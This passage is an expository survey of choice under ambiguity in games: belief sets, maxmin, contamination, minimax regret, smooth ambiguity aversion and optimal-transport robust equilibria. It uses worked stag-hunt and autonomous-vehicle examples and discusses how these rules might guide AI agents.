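The strategies stop changing after finitely many rounds, but the types may keep changing. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin first give each player in their example four types, and find that none of them meets the fourth condition in the sequence. They can add a type for every further condition, but only a limiting type, with a belief for every step, meets every condition. The theory allows such a type because a set can contain infinitely many beliefs.

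The theorem depends on having so many types. With a smaller collection, the conditions lead only to what Brandenburger and colleagues call a self-admissible set. This is roughly a group of strategies for each player in which none is weakly dominated, either in the full game or when the other player keeps to their group. In the earlier game where Ann can take a certain 2, one such set has Ann taking the 2 and Bob playing r. Her narrow belief gives r probability 1, and her wide belief gives ℓ at most 2/3, so taking the 2 is best under both. Under iterated admissibility, she would instead give up the 2 to try for 3. If past experience limits the beliefs that players consider possible in each other, they can meet every condition and still play safe.

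### Sets compared with ranked lists

Ranked beliefs and unanimity each give up a different part of ordinary expected-payoff reasoning. A player with ranked beliefs can compare any two options, but uses the lower-ranked beliefs only to break ties. Under unanimity, small changes in payoffs change expected payoffs only slightly, but the player cannot always compare two options.

"Assumes" also has a weaker meaning here than with ranked beliefs, where it meant "considers infinitely more likely". In the three-by-four example, Ann assumes Bob is rational even though her wide belief gives the irrational strategy D probability 1/4. An ordinary reader would hardly say that someone with both of Ann's beliefs takes Bob's rationality for granted. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin acknowledge that their version is weak, but consider it natural for the problem they want to solve.

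In return, their conditions can all hold at once in every finite game. Unlike a finite list, a set of beliefs does not run out of places, so the endless condition can hold with continuous types and a full-support requirement that extends to what Bob might be thinking.

Ranked beliefs can also be made to work in every finite game, but Keisler and Lee had to give up continuity to do this, and Catonini and De Vito had to weaken the requirement of caution. Catonini and De Vito's result holds even if all the players are certain that everyone is cautious, which the earlier accounts based on ranked beliefs cannot allow in some games. They see the approach with unranked sets as complementary to theirs. The remaining advantage of sets is mostly simplicity, since the definitions are close to the ordinary ones for a single belief.

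### When no choice is best under every belief

The existence result guarantees that some types meet the conditions, but not that a player with a given set of beliefs will have a rational choice. A small change to the example can leave Ann without one. Her wide belief gives D a probability of 1/4. If that probability were any higher, with A, B and C still equally likely, L would be her only best reply under the wide belief. L would still not be a best reply under the narrow belief, so she would have no rational choice.

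Bob's position is stranger. Suppose he holds two full-support beliefs that disagree about whether H or M is more likely.

| Bob's strategy | H 50%, M 30%, L 20% | H 30%, M 50%, L 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

C gives Bob a payoff of 2 whatever Ann does, but it fails the unanimity test because some other choice is better under each belief. So robustness in this sense neither guarantees protection against losses nor follows from it.

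Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin say that a player without a robust choice is not rational, and they call types that have one decisive. Theories of games with several moves require players to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and they compare decisiveness with this requirement because a player who breaks it may also have no best plan. The comparison isn't fully convincing. A player who revises her beliefs incorrectly has made an error she could fix, but Bob may hold two different beliefs simply because he has little evidence about Ann, and calling him irrational gives him no reason to discard either.

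A weaker rule would require only an undominated choice, one that no alternative beats under every belief in the set. Such a choice always exists, and Bewley requires nothing stronger. But suppose Ann's wide belief gives D a probability of 1/3 and the other three strategies 2/9 each. L then yields about 1.22 under that belief and 1/3 under the narrow one, while H yields 1 under both. The weaker rule would therefore allow L even though Ann assumes that Bob is rational, and the link with iterated admissibility would no longer hold.

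An AI system that has to act needs a further rule for these cases. It could follow what Bewley calls inertia, staying with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every belief. Bewley says inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it. Inertia does protect the system against a counterpart who offers a series of swaps that would return it to where it began, minus a small fee. The system would accept a swap only if it raised the expected payoff under every belief, and the swaps in such a series cannot all do that.

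But inertia needs a sensible status quo, and there may not be one in a first encounter with a new counterpart. Inertia can also go wrong if the agent makes its plan without considering unlikely offers. In Bewley's example, a borrower may later be offered insurance against a low income. However unlikely the offer is, borrowing slightly more and planning to buy the insurance if it is offered is better under every belief than the plan that ignored the offer.

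The system could also refuse to deal or refer the decision to a person. But refusal is a strategy with its own payoffs, and like Bob's guaranteed 2, it may fail the unanimity test. A designer who wants the system to refuse whenever its beliefs favor different options has to add that as a separate instruction.

Gilboa and colleagues show how to add a second rule to unanimity systematically. They use unanimity for choices that a decision maker can convince others are right. The second rule is a complete ranking, which they use for choices that others cannot convince her are wrong. This ranking must agree with unanimity wherever unanimity gives an answer. If unanimity does not rate an uncertain option at least as highly as a certain one, the decision maker must take the certain one. Together with some standard requirements, these two conditions imply that the second rule is maxmin, which chooses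 the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set of beliefs. Under maxmin, Bob would play C.

They call the second condition "Caution", but it is a preference for certainty and is unrelated to full support. They accept that it is demanding. Without it, the second rule could use a smaller set of beliefs, or even a single belief from the original set. With a single belief, the system would go back to maximising ordinary expected payoff whenever unanimity gives no answer. The choice of second rule therefore largely determines how the system behaves when its beliefs conflict.

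### Does caution change the choice?

In Samuelson's game, caution breaks Bob's tie in favour of L. But once Ann's set contains certainty that Bob will play L, only T could be best for her under every belief in the set. If T is not also best under her wide belief, no strategy meets the requirement.

For example, if Ann loses 1,000 by playing T against R, T passes only if *r* is at most 1/1,002, the threshold found earlier. If the loss were a million, *r* could be at most about one in a million. Ann's prescribed choice stays the same as the loss grows because fewer beliefs count as compatible with rationality. For players in her position, the theorem restricts a cautious player's beliefs more than it explains how caution affects her choice.

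Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin have a partial answer. They claim only that each iteratively admissible strategy is rational for some type who reasons in this way, not that everyone who plays such a strategy does so. They also argue that the theory can be tested, since experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl offer ways to detect whether people's preferences are incomplete in the sense it requires. Such experiments could show that people hold sets of beliefs, but not that people usually have a choice that is best under every belief in their set.

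When the loss is 1,000, unanimity has one practical advantage over a ranked list. If Ann ranks L first and R second, she plays T and gets no sign that anything is wrong. If she uses a set in which *r* is 1%, she finds that her beliefs disagree, and a system built this way could raise an alarm. But unanimity does not select D here, because that would require every belief in her set to give R a probability of at least 1/1,002. Ann would have to drop her certainty of L, and with it the assumption that Bob is rational and cautious.

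## Choosing by the worst case or by regret

If Ann stands to lose 1,000 against R and one of her beliefs gives R a 1% chance, unanimity doesn't determine which action she should choose. Maxmin, minimax regret and related rules are forms of costly caution that always select an action. Unlike ranked beliefs, they let a large loss against an unlikely strategy outweigh a gain against the expected one.

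### The worst case over a set of beliefs

Maxmin, in full maxmin expected utility, picks the strategy *s* with the highest value V(*s*), where *C* is the agent's set of beliefs:

V(*s*) = min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[u(*s*)]

In the stag hunt, a belief is the probability *p* that the counterpart hunts stag. Suppose *C* contains every *p* from 0.7 to 0.95. In the worst case, hunting stag is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, while hunting hare is worth 3, so the agent hunts hare. Only the lowest *p* matters, and the agent hunts stag only if the lowest *p* is at least 3/4. If *C* contains every *p* from 0 to 1, the rule becomes full maxmin, which picks the security strategy, hare.

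In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Standard theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same result whatever happens. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. Together with some routine conditions, these assumptions imply that the person acts as if applying maxmin to a particular set of beliefs.

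Matching pennies shows why a mixture can be attractive. If the agent has no idea what the counterpart will show, heads and tails each have a worst case of −1, but choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 0. Heads and tails can't both have negative expected payoffs under any single probability that the counterpart shows heads, because when one is negative, the other is positive.

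### Giving some weight to the unexpected

Full maxmin ignores whatever the agent has learned about its counterpart. The contamination model keeps the agent's best estimate, π, but gives a weight *e* to an arbitrary strategy. Eichberger and Kelsey (1994), in *Non-additive beliefs and game theory*, use an equivalent formula and call 1 − *e* the player's degree of confidence:

V(*s*) = (1 − *e*) × E*π*[u(*s*)] + *e* × (worst payoff from *s*)

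When *e* is 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected payoff, and when *e* is 1, it compares only the worst payoffs. If it estimates a 0.95 chance that the counterpart will hunt stag, it hunts stag as long as 4 × 0.95 × (1 − *e*) is at least 3, so *e* can be at most about 0.21.

The same threshold comes from comparing what the agent loses and gains by hunting hare. Under its estimate, hunting hare gets the agent 3 instead of 3.8, a loss of 0.8. If the counterpart hunts hare, hunting hare leaves the agent better off by 3. The expected loss and gain are equal when *e* is 0.8/(0.8 + 3), which is 0.21.

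When hunting stag alone costs 100, much less contamination is enough to make hunting hare the better choice. With an estimate of 0.995, hunting stag is worth 3.48(1 − *e*) − 100*e*, which falls below hare's 3 once *e* exceeds about 0.5%. An agent that allowed for 1% contamination would have avoided the earlier mistake of hunting stag when the true probability was 0.98.

If Ann expects L but gives weight *e* to an arbitrary strategy, T is worth 1 − 1,001*e* and D is worth 0, because L is D's worst case. She therefore prefers D once *e* exceeds 1/1,001. If she can randomise, she does slightly better by playing T with probability 1/1,002 and D otherwise, which earns her about 0.001 on average whatever Bob does.

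### Smooth ambiguity aversion

A less abrupt rule gives each belief in the set its own weight. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, apply this approach to games. The agent calculates a strategy's expected payoff under each belief π, transforms the result with an increasing function φ, and averages using weights μ:

V(*s*) = Σ μ(π) × φ(E*π*[u(*s*)])

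If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected payoff. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as payoffs rise, low expected payoffs count for more than high ones.

Suppose the agent gives 90% weight to the belief that the counterpart always hunts stag and 10% to the belief that it hunts stag half the time. The average probability is again 0.95. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 under the first belief and 2 under the second, while hunting hare gives 3 under both. Let φ(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion. The agent hunts stag if 0.9exp(−*a*) + 0.1exp(*a*) is at most 1, which holds for *a* up to ln 9, or about 2.2. When *a* is 1, hunting stag is as good as a certain payoff of 3.51. When *a* is 3, it is as good as a certain payoff of 2.76, so the agent hunts hare. As *a* grows, the value of hunting stag approaches 2, its value under maxmin.

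### Minimax regret

The regret of a strategy *s* against a counterpart strategy *c* is its shortfall from the best alternative:

R(*s*, *c*) = max over *s′* of u(*s′*, *c*) − u(*s*, *c*)

An agent using minimax regret chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. If it hunts stag alone, it gets 0 when it could have had 3, so its regret is 3. If it hunts hare while the counterpart hunts stag, it gets 3 when it could have had 4, so its regret is 1. So without randomising, it would hunt hare.

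If the agent hunts stag with probability *q*, its expected regret is 1 − *q* when the counterpart hunts stag and 3*q* when the counterpart hunts hare. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 1/4, so the agent hunts stag a quarter of the time and its expected regret is 3/4 in either case.

### Why the rules differ

| Rule | Agent's choice | Expected payoff if *p* is 0.95 | Expected payoff if *p* is 0 |
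|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, estimate 0.95 | Stag | 3.8 | 0 |
| Contamination, *e* = 0.1 | Stag | 3.8 | 0 |
| Contamination, *e* = 0.25 | Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Full maxmin | Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Minimax regret over all strategies | Stag 1/4, hare 3/4 | 3.2 | 2.25 |

An agent using full maxmin compares only the worst payoffs, so it would still hunt hare if hunting stag together paid 100 instead of 4. With that higher payoff, an agent minimizing its maximum regret would hunt stag 97% of the time, because it also counts the payoff it could miss. Under contamination with an estimate of 0.95, the agent would hunt stag for any *e* up to about 0.97.

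If one strategy is best under every belief in the set, it has no regret under any of them and also has the highest worst case. Maxmin and minimax regret can therefore both select this unanimous choice, and they differ only when different beliefs favor different strategies. With beliefs ranging from 0.5 to 0.95, for example, maxmin picks hare and minimax regret picks stag with probability 4/9.

### When both players are cautious

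*Nash Equilibrium Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) extended Nash equilibrium to two players who face this kind of uncertainty. In the version that Eichberger and Kelsey use, each player has an estimate of the other's play and limited confidence in it. The beliefs form an equilibrium if each player's estimate gives positive probability only to strategies that are best for the other player, given that player's own beliefs. Such an equilibrium exists for any levels of confidence.

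In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to hunt stag values doing the same at 4(1 − *e*). Hunting stag together is an equilibrium if *e* is at most 1/4 for both players. If *e* is above 1/4 for both, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, and each gets 3 instead of 4.

The problem gets worse with more players. In an example from Eichberger and Kelsey, several communities choose high or low effort to prevent pollution, and the lowest effort determines the result. A community that makes a low effort gets 1. A community that makes a high effort gets 2 if all the others do too, and 0 otherwise. With *n* communities that treat each other's choices as independent, high effort is an equilibrium only if (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1/2, where 1 − *e* is a community's confidence in each of the others. At 95% confidence, this condition holds for at most 14 communities.

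Eichberger and Kelsey also prove that at low confidence every equilibrium consists of maximin strategies, and that at high confidence two players behave as in a Nash equilibrium. Even slight doubt rules out weakly dominated strategies if no two strategies of a player have the same worst payoff. Bob's worst payoffs differ in Samuelson's game, where L guarantees him 1 and R guarantees him 0. When worst payoffs tie, a weakly dominated strategy can survive, so this form of caution cannot always replace tie-breaking caution.

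Later variants, such as the one in Eichberger and Kelsey's *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (2014), let ambiguity make players hopeful as well as fearful. One common formula splits the weight *e* between the best and worst payoffs. In the stag hunt with an estimate of 0.95 and *e* at 0.5, an agent that gives all of *e* to the worst payoff values stag at 1.9. An agent that gives 40% of *e* to the worst payoff and 60% to the best values stag at 3.1 and chooses it.

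### Does irrational play call for a set of beliefs?

Rothe's *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* argues that beliefs about a non-rational player should be represented by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. If a theory of rational play singles out certain strategies as rational, it gives no reason to expect any one of the remaining strategies more than another. Beliefs about a non-rational player should therefore exclude nothing, which a single distribution cannot express.

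In Rothe's example, a counterpart can take a guaranteed payoff of 4 or enter a game in which it can get at most 3, so a rational counterpart never enters. If it does enter, one of its two moves is best whatever the agent does, and the agent's best reply to that move earns 1. But if the agent makes that reply and the counterpart makes its other move, the agent loses 99. Under standard theory, the agent should trust the counterpart to play rationally from then on, even though it has just made an irrational choice. An agent that assumes the worst instead chooses a move that guarantees it 0.

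Rothe's formula for the agent's choice resembles the contamination formula, but *e* is now the probability that the counterpart is not rational. The agent expects a rational counterpart to play the strategy the theory predicts, and assumes a non-rational one will play whatever is worst for the agent.

The argument's first premise, that the theory singles out the rational strategies, fails in many games. In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare can both be rational. A theory that selects only stag implies that a hunter who hunts hare out of reasonable doubt about the agent is not rational.

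An agent may have information about non-rational play even though the theory gives none. Rothe acknowledges that people in experiments sometimes depart from rational play in systematic ways, which could justify narrower beliefs. A developer who can run a counterpart many times may know its typical mistakes well.

The case against using a uniform distribution instead is stronger. If the agent gives stag and hare equal probability, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2. If it lists "hare in the morning" and "hare in the evening" separately and gives all three strategies equal probability, that payoff drops to 4/3, although nothing in the game has changed. As Rothe points out, adding a copy of a strategy does not change the worst case.

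Even if an agent should represent its beliefs as a set, that doesn't by itself justify choosing by the worst case. Rothe assumes complete aversion to uncertainty, but calls this extreme and notes that an agent could instead use a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. The argument also relies on a precise value for *e*, and an agent that cannot predict irrational play may be no better able to estimate *e*.

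These choices can change the outcome. Dow and Werlang showed that two uncertain players may cooperate in the first round of a twice-repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although standard reasoning rules this out. This can happen when each believes the other will cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first. In Rothe's account, both players defect in both rounds, because the worst a non-rational player can do in the second round is defect, whatever happened in the first.

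### How people play

In *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, Kelsey and le Roux (2014) tested 80 people in New Delhi and Exeter. The column player could choose a safe payoff *x* or try to coordinate with the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, *x* |
| **Bottom** | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, *x* |

The value of *x* varied from 60 to 260 over six rounds, and players got no feedback between rounds. No Nash equilibrium includes the safe option at any of these values, but column players often chose it. Contamination could explain this. For a column player who expects Bottom, Left is worth 300(1 − *e*), so when *x* is 260 the safe option is better once *e* exceeds 0.13.

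A simpler explanation, however, is that column players were maximising expected payoff. Row players split their choices about evenly between Top and Bottom, so Left earned only about 150 on average. A column player who predicted this would have expected to earn more from the safe option in the four rounds where *x* was 170 or more. Safe choices in those rounds are evidence against Nash equilibrium, but not clear evidence of ambiguity aversion.

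The same people also bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They were unwilling to accept a smaller prize for a bet with known odds. Those who did choose the known odds were not significantly more likely to play safe in the game.

*Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory* (Calford, 2017) measured people's aversion to risk and to ambiguity separately before they played the main game. In that game, the row player could choose a safe 18 or one of two options that paid 25 or 14 depending on the counterpart's move. Whatever probabilities the player assigns to those moves, at least one of the risky options has an expected payoff of 19.5 or more, so only someone averse to risk or ambiguity would choose the safe one. Both kinds of aversion affected people's choices, as did their beliefs about the other player's preferences.

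But a player who tossed a coin between the two risky options would have an expected payoff of 19.5 whatever the counterpart did. A program that applies maxmin to randomised strategies would therefore never choose the safe payoff of 18, so the behaviour of ambiguity-averse people is a poor guide to how it would act.

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to the stag hunt, reported in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*. They asked 228 people in Berlin, almost all students, how much money they would accept instead of playing. Participants also priced lotteries with the same prizes and known odds. In the stag hunt, the risky option paid €25 or €5 and the safer one €20 or €15. In a second game, about entering a market, players did better by choosing differently from each other.

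Bruttel and colleagues counted people as pessimistic if they valued a game as though the better outcome were less likely than they had said. They removed 102 people who gave inconsistent answers, and one of the remaining people had no usable estimate.

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 73 | 41 | 11 |
| Market entry | 26 | 92 | 7 |

The pattern is the same when the inconsistent answers are included. The typical person showed no general dislike of depending on someone else's choice, and 81 of the 126 people with consistent answers took the risky option in the stag hunt. A single value of *e* for each person cannot explain these results, because contamination produces only pessimism.

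Other evidence is also mixed. Bruttel and colleagues cite an experiment by Asen Ivanov in which 32% of people liked strategic uncertainty and 22% disliked it, and one by Ben Greiner that found strong aversion to it. In *Strategic Uncertainty and Probabilistic Sophistication*, Aoyagi, Masuda and Nishimura (2021) found that people's judgements broke the laws of probability more when they concerned another player's choice in a game than when they concerned a draw from an urn. This suggests that many people do not assign a single probability to an opponent's choice.

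In all these games, people played other people, and how ambiguous they find a game may depend on who the opponent is. Calford mentions an earlier study in which "grannies" seemed harder to predict than game theorists. The experiments are most useful to AI agents for predicting human counterparts, who may be more wary in a stag hunt than their stated beliefs imply. They also suggest that a developer should measure an agent's caution in the kind of game it will play, since people's caution did not carry over from urns to games. The experiments do not show how much caution would have been profitable.

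### Objections and replies

Under maxmin, the least plausible belief in the set can determine the choice. An agent whose set runs from 0.8 to 0.95 hunts stag. Adding a scenario in which *p* is 0.5 makes the agent hunt hare, however unlikely everyone thinks the scenario is. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory this cannot happen by accident, because the set is whatever best describes the person's choices, so someone unmoved by the scenario does not have it in their set. But this does not help a developer, who has to choose the set before there are any choices to describe.

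The other rules limit the problem. Contamination caps the weight of the unexpected at *e*. Under smooth aversion, a belief with less weight has less influence. When *a* is 1 and the agent otherwise believes *p* is 0.95, a 1% weight on the far-fetched scenario lowers the value of stag only from 3.8 to 3.75. But smooth aversion requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own beliefs, even though it adopted a set of beliefs because it could not justify a single distribution.

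Assuming the worst may also seem paranoid when the counterpart has no wish to cause harm. A partner who hunts hare while the agent hunts stag, for example, gets 3 instead of 4. Rothe replies that a maxmin agent has reason to guard against the harmful move if it cannot rule that move out, whereas an agent with a single belief would have to expect the move to justify guarding against it so heavily. This answers the objection, but the agent still loses the benefits of cooperation.

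The case for regret is that it also penalises missed opportunities. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) consider someone who starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and sees one signal whose accuracy is unknown and could be anywhere from useless to perfect. Under maxmin, the worst case is a useless signal, so the person ignores it and stays at 50%. Under minimax regret, the person moves to 75%, halfway between ignoring the signal and trusting it completely.

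But regret depends on which options are available, even ones the agent would never choose. Suppose an agent that does not randomise gets a third option in the stag hunt, which pays 8 if the counterpart hunts stag and −10 if it hunts hare. The largest regrets are now 4 for stag, 5 for hare and 13 for the new option, so the agent switches from hare to stag. A counterpart that can add options could use this to steer the agent.

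Counterparts can also exploit ambiguity aversion. Hanany and colleagues describe a large country that wants two small ones to make peace and can punish one of them if talks fail. Each small country will agree only if it thinks its own chance of being punished is high enough, and no known odds make that chance high enough for both. By hiding the odds, the large country can make both fear the worst and agree. The result here is peace, but the same tactic could extract concessions from any agent known to assume the worst.

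Using a single probability amounts to setting *e* to zero, so the further objection that the choice of set, or of *e*, is arbitrary applies to it too. The developer also doesn't need an exact value of *e*, only to know whether it is above or below the threshold at which the agent should switch actions. In the stag hunt with an estimate of 0.95, that threshold is 0.21, so a developer who is confident that *e* is between 0.02 and 0.1 can let the agent hunt stag. If an agent that hunts stag alone loses 100 and the estimate is 0.995, the agent should hunt hare for the same range of *e*. The exact value matters only when the plausible range includes the threshold, and then the developer needs evidence about how far counterparts stray from predictions.

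## How much deviation to guard against

An agent can guard against every strategy within a chosen distance of the one it predicts its counterpart will use, rather than giving some weight to an arbitrary strategy as in the contamination model. These strategies make up its ambiguity set. A larger set covers larger deviations, and the distance measure determines which deviations count as small.

### Strategically robust equilibrium

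Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, build an equilibrium concept on this idea. Let *c* be the counterpart's predicted strategy and δ the largest distance the agent guards against, called the radius. The agent values a strategy *s* at its worst expected payoff within that radius:

V(*s*) = min over all *c′* within distance δ of *c* of E[u(*s*, *c′*)]

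Two strategies form a strategically robust equilibrium if each has the highest such value when *c* is the strategy the other player uses. So each player predicts the other correctly, as in a Nash equilibrium, but prepares for the prediction to be somewhat wrong. If δ is 0, the set contains only the prediction, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. If δ is large enough for the set to contain every strategy, each player uses a security strategy.

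The simplest distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one strategy into the other. Suppose each player in the stag hunt predicts that the other will hunt stag. The worst the other can do within δ of that prediction is to hunt hare with probability δ, so hunting stag has a worst-case expected payoff of 4(1 − δ). Hunting stag together is therefore an equilibrium for any δ up to 1/4, the same threshold as in the contamination model.

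Lanzetti and colleagues prove that every finite game has a strategically robust equilibrium at every radius, and that finding one to any chosen precision is in PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions always exist but may take very long to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in this class, so robustness does not make the task harder in this sense. This is surprising because each player has to consider infinitely many deviations. The proof replaces the limit on distance with a penalty per unit of distance, which each player chooses along with a strategy. This turns the problem into finding a Nash equilibrium of a different game.

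### The vehicle and the pedestrians

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the effect of the radius with a father and daughter who want to cross a road as an autonomous vehicle approaches. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the family waits, the vehicle gains most by maintaining its speed, less by decelerating and nothing by stopping. If the vehicle maintains its speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. The losses are much smaller in a collision at a lower speed.

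Distance here is total variation, so the radius runs from 0 to 1. These are the equilibria in which nobody randomises:

| Radius | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| From about 0.66 | Stop and wait |

There is also a mixed equilibrium, which shifts gradually as the radius grows and disappears at 0.11.

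If the vehicle predicts that the family will wait, the worst strategy in its set is for the family to cross with probability δ. The vehicle therefore decelerates once it allows for a 3% chance of crossing, and stops once it allows for about a 66% chance. "Stop and cross" fails once the family allows for an 11% chance that the vehicle will drive on, because crossing is then no longer worth the risk.

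Decelerating is cautious, but a vehicle that was sure the family would wait would do better to maintain its speed, so "decelerate and wait" is not a Nash equilibrium. Lanzetti and colleagues calculated the vehicle's average payoff as more pedestrians crossed when they should have waited. With no crossings, decelerating does almost as well as maintaining speed. When 3% cross, decelerating has a higher average payoff and less variation, while stopping always has a payoff of zero. This result matches the 0.03 threshold because both calculations compare the same two actions at the same chance of crossing, so it is not separate evidence.

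Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would decelerate too. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* compared four game-theoretic models of such encounters and concluded that people do not follow the Nash equilibrium. Robust play could explain this, but so could many other things.

At radii between 0.03 and 0.11, caution does not determine who goes first. A vehicle that expects the family to wait slows down, and a family that expects the vehicle to stop crosses, so they may collide at low speed. A moderate radius doesn't help an agent that has predicted the wrong equilibrium, because it guards only against small departures from the prediction, and the other side's actual strategy is at a distance of 1 from it.

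### Which deviations count as small

Total variation treats all changes of action alike. It is a special case of optimal transport, which lets the designer choose how far apart the actions are. The distance between two strategies is then the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.

Suppose the family predicts that the vehicle will stop, and its designer places "decelerate" at a distance of 1 from "stop" and "maintain" at a distance of 2. With a radius of 0.1, the family guards against a 10% chance that the vehicle only decelerates, but a 5% chance that it maintains its speed. Guarding less against more distant actions makes sense for errors of degree, such as braking too gently or quoting a slightly wrong price. It makes less sense for a counterpart with unexpected goals, which may choose the most distant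 action on purpose.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative, works differently:

KL(*c′*, *c*) = Σ *c′*(*a*) × log[*c′*(*a*) / *c*(*a*)]

The sum runs over the counterpart's actions *a*. The divergence is infinite if *c′* gives positive probability to an action that *c* gives zero. So if an agent is certain that its counterpart will hunt stag, its Kullback-Leibler set contains only that prediction, however large the radius. An optimal-transport set of any positive radius also includes strategies with some chance of hunting hare, which is partly why Lanzetti and colleagues chose optimal transport. Swapping *c* and *c′* in the formula would allow strategies that add new actions, but would exclude any strategy that drops an action the prediction includes.

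With several counterparts, the agent must also consider whether they might deviate together. Lanzetti and colleagues' set covers the counterparts' joint behaviour, including correlated deviations. In the earlier pollution example, a community that expected high effort from all the others would make a high effort itself for any joint radius up to 1/2. If 13 others each have an independent 5% chance of failing to make a high effort, the chance that at least one fails is 49%, just inside that limit. If all 13 rely on copies of the same AI model and fail together, the chance is only 5%. The right radius therefore depends on how similar the counterparts are and how reliable each one is. For large populations, *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) simplifies the problem by placing the set around the players' combined behaviour.

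### A penalty instead of a limit

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, set no limit on how far the counterpart might deviate. Instead, the agent imagines an adversary who chooses the counterpart's strategy but pays a penalty for departing from the prediction. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the agent's value for a strategy is

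V(*s*) = min over all *c′* of { E[u(*s*, *c′*)] + (1/τ) × KL(*c′*, *c*) }

The same value has a simpler form that needs only the predicted strategy:

V(*s*) = −(1/τ) × log E*c*[exp(−τ u(*s*))]

A larger τ lowers the adversary's penalty for deviating from the prediction, so the agent is more cautious. This caution is strategic risk aversion, an aversion to losses caused by the counterpart's choices. The agent maximises ordinary expected payoff as τ approaches zero, and comes closer to planning for the worst case among the actions possible under the prediction as τ grows.

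In the stag hunt, if the estimated probability that the other player hunts stag is 0.95, hunting stag is worth −(1/τ) × log(0.95exp(−4τ) + 0.05). This falls to 3, the value of hunting hare, when τ is about 0.82. The imagined adversary has then cut the probability from 0.95 to 0.42, which lowers the expected payoff of hunting stag to 1.68. The adversary's penalty adds the other 1.32 to bring the value to 3.

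This threshold applies if the agent picks a single action or values each action separately. Mazumdar and colleagues also define an aggregate version, in which the agent values a mixture as a whole and can therefore hedge. In that version, it always hunts stag when τ is below about 0.46, and hunts stag with probability 0.46/τ when τ is higher.

The table shows the lowest level of caution at which an agent choosing a single action switches from stag to hare. In the last two columns, an agent that hunts stag alone loses 100.

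| Form of caution | Estimate 0.95, original payoffs | Estimate 0.995, loss of 100 | Estimate 1, loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation radius | 0.20 | 0.0046 | 0.0096 |
| Contamination weight | 0.21 | 0.0046 | 0.0096 |
| Kullback-Leibler penalty, τ | 0.82 | 0.012 | Never switches |

The last entry reflects the infinite penalty for any action outside the prediction. Mazumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that players are also imprecise. Each player maximises

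V(*s*) + *b* × H(*s*), where H(*s*) = −Σ *s*(*a*) × log *s*(*a*)

H is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and *b* measures the player's imprecision. Giving a small probability to an unused action always raises the entropy term by more than it can lower the payoff. Every player therefore uses every action sometimes, and better actions more often. If each player's strategy maximises this sum for that player, the strategies form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. "Quantal response" is the standard name for this kind of imprecise choice.

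With the entropy term, the prediction gives every action a positive probability, but some of these probabilities can be very small. A counterpart that values stag at 4 and hare at 3 hunts hare 12% of the time if *b* is 0.5, but only about once in 22,000 hunts if *b* is 0.1. At the lower *b*, an agent with the original payoffs needs a τ of about 3.3 to switch to hare. Unlike Selten's trembles, these mistakes do not shrink to zero, so a large enough loss can change the agent's choice.

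The effect of τ also depends on the stakes. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 changes an agent's caution as much as multiplying τ by 1,000. An agent tuned on small transactions would therefore act in large ones almost as if the worst were certain. With a total-variation radius, scaling all payoffs by a positive number leaves the thresholds unchanged.

### Equilibria that agents can find

The main attraction of this approach is computational. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that players can find some of these equilibria by no-regret learning, meaning any learning rule whose average regret shrinks to zero. For two players, they treat the two imagined adversaries as players and show that average play in the resulting four-player game gives an equilibrium of the original game. This works if the product of the players' *b* values is high enough. The threshold depends on the form and degree of each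 player's risk aversion, but not on the payoffs.

Under related conditions, *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that there is only one equilibrium and that a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly. Players who meet these conditions could not have both "stag together" and "hare together" as equilibria of the stag hunt. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) shows that stability matters to agents that estimate payoffs from experience, because an arbitrarily small error in the estimates can make a Nash equilibrium calculation jump to a different strategy.

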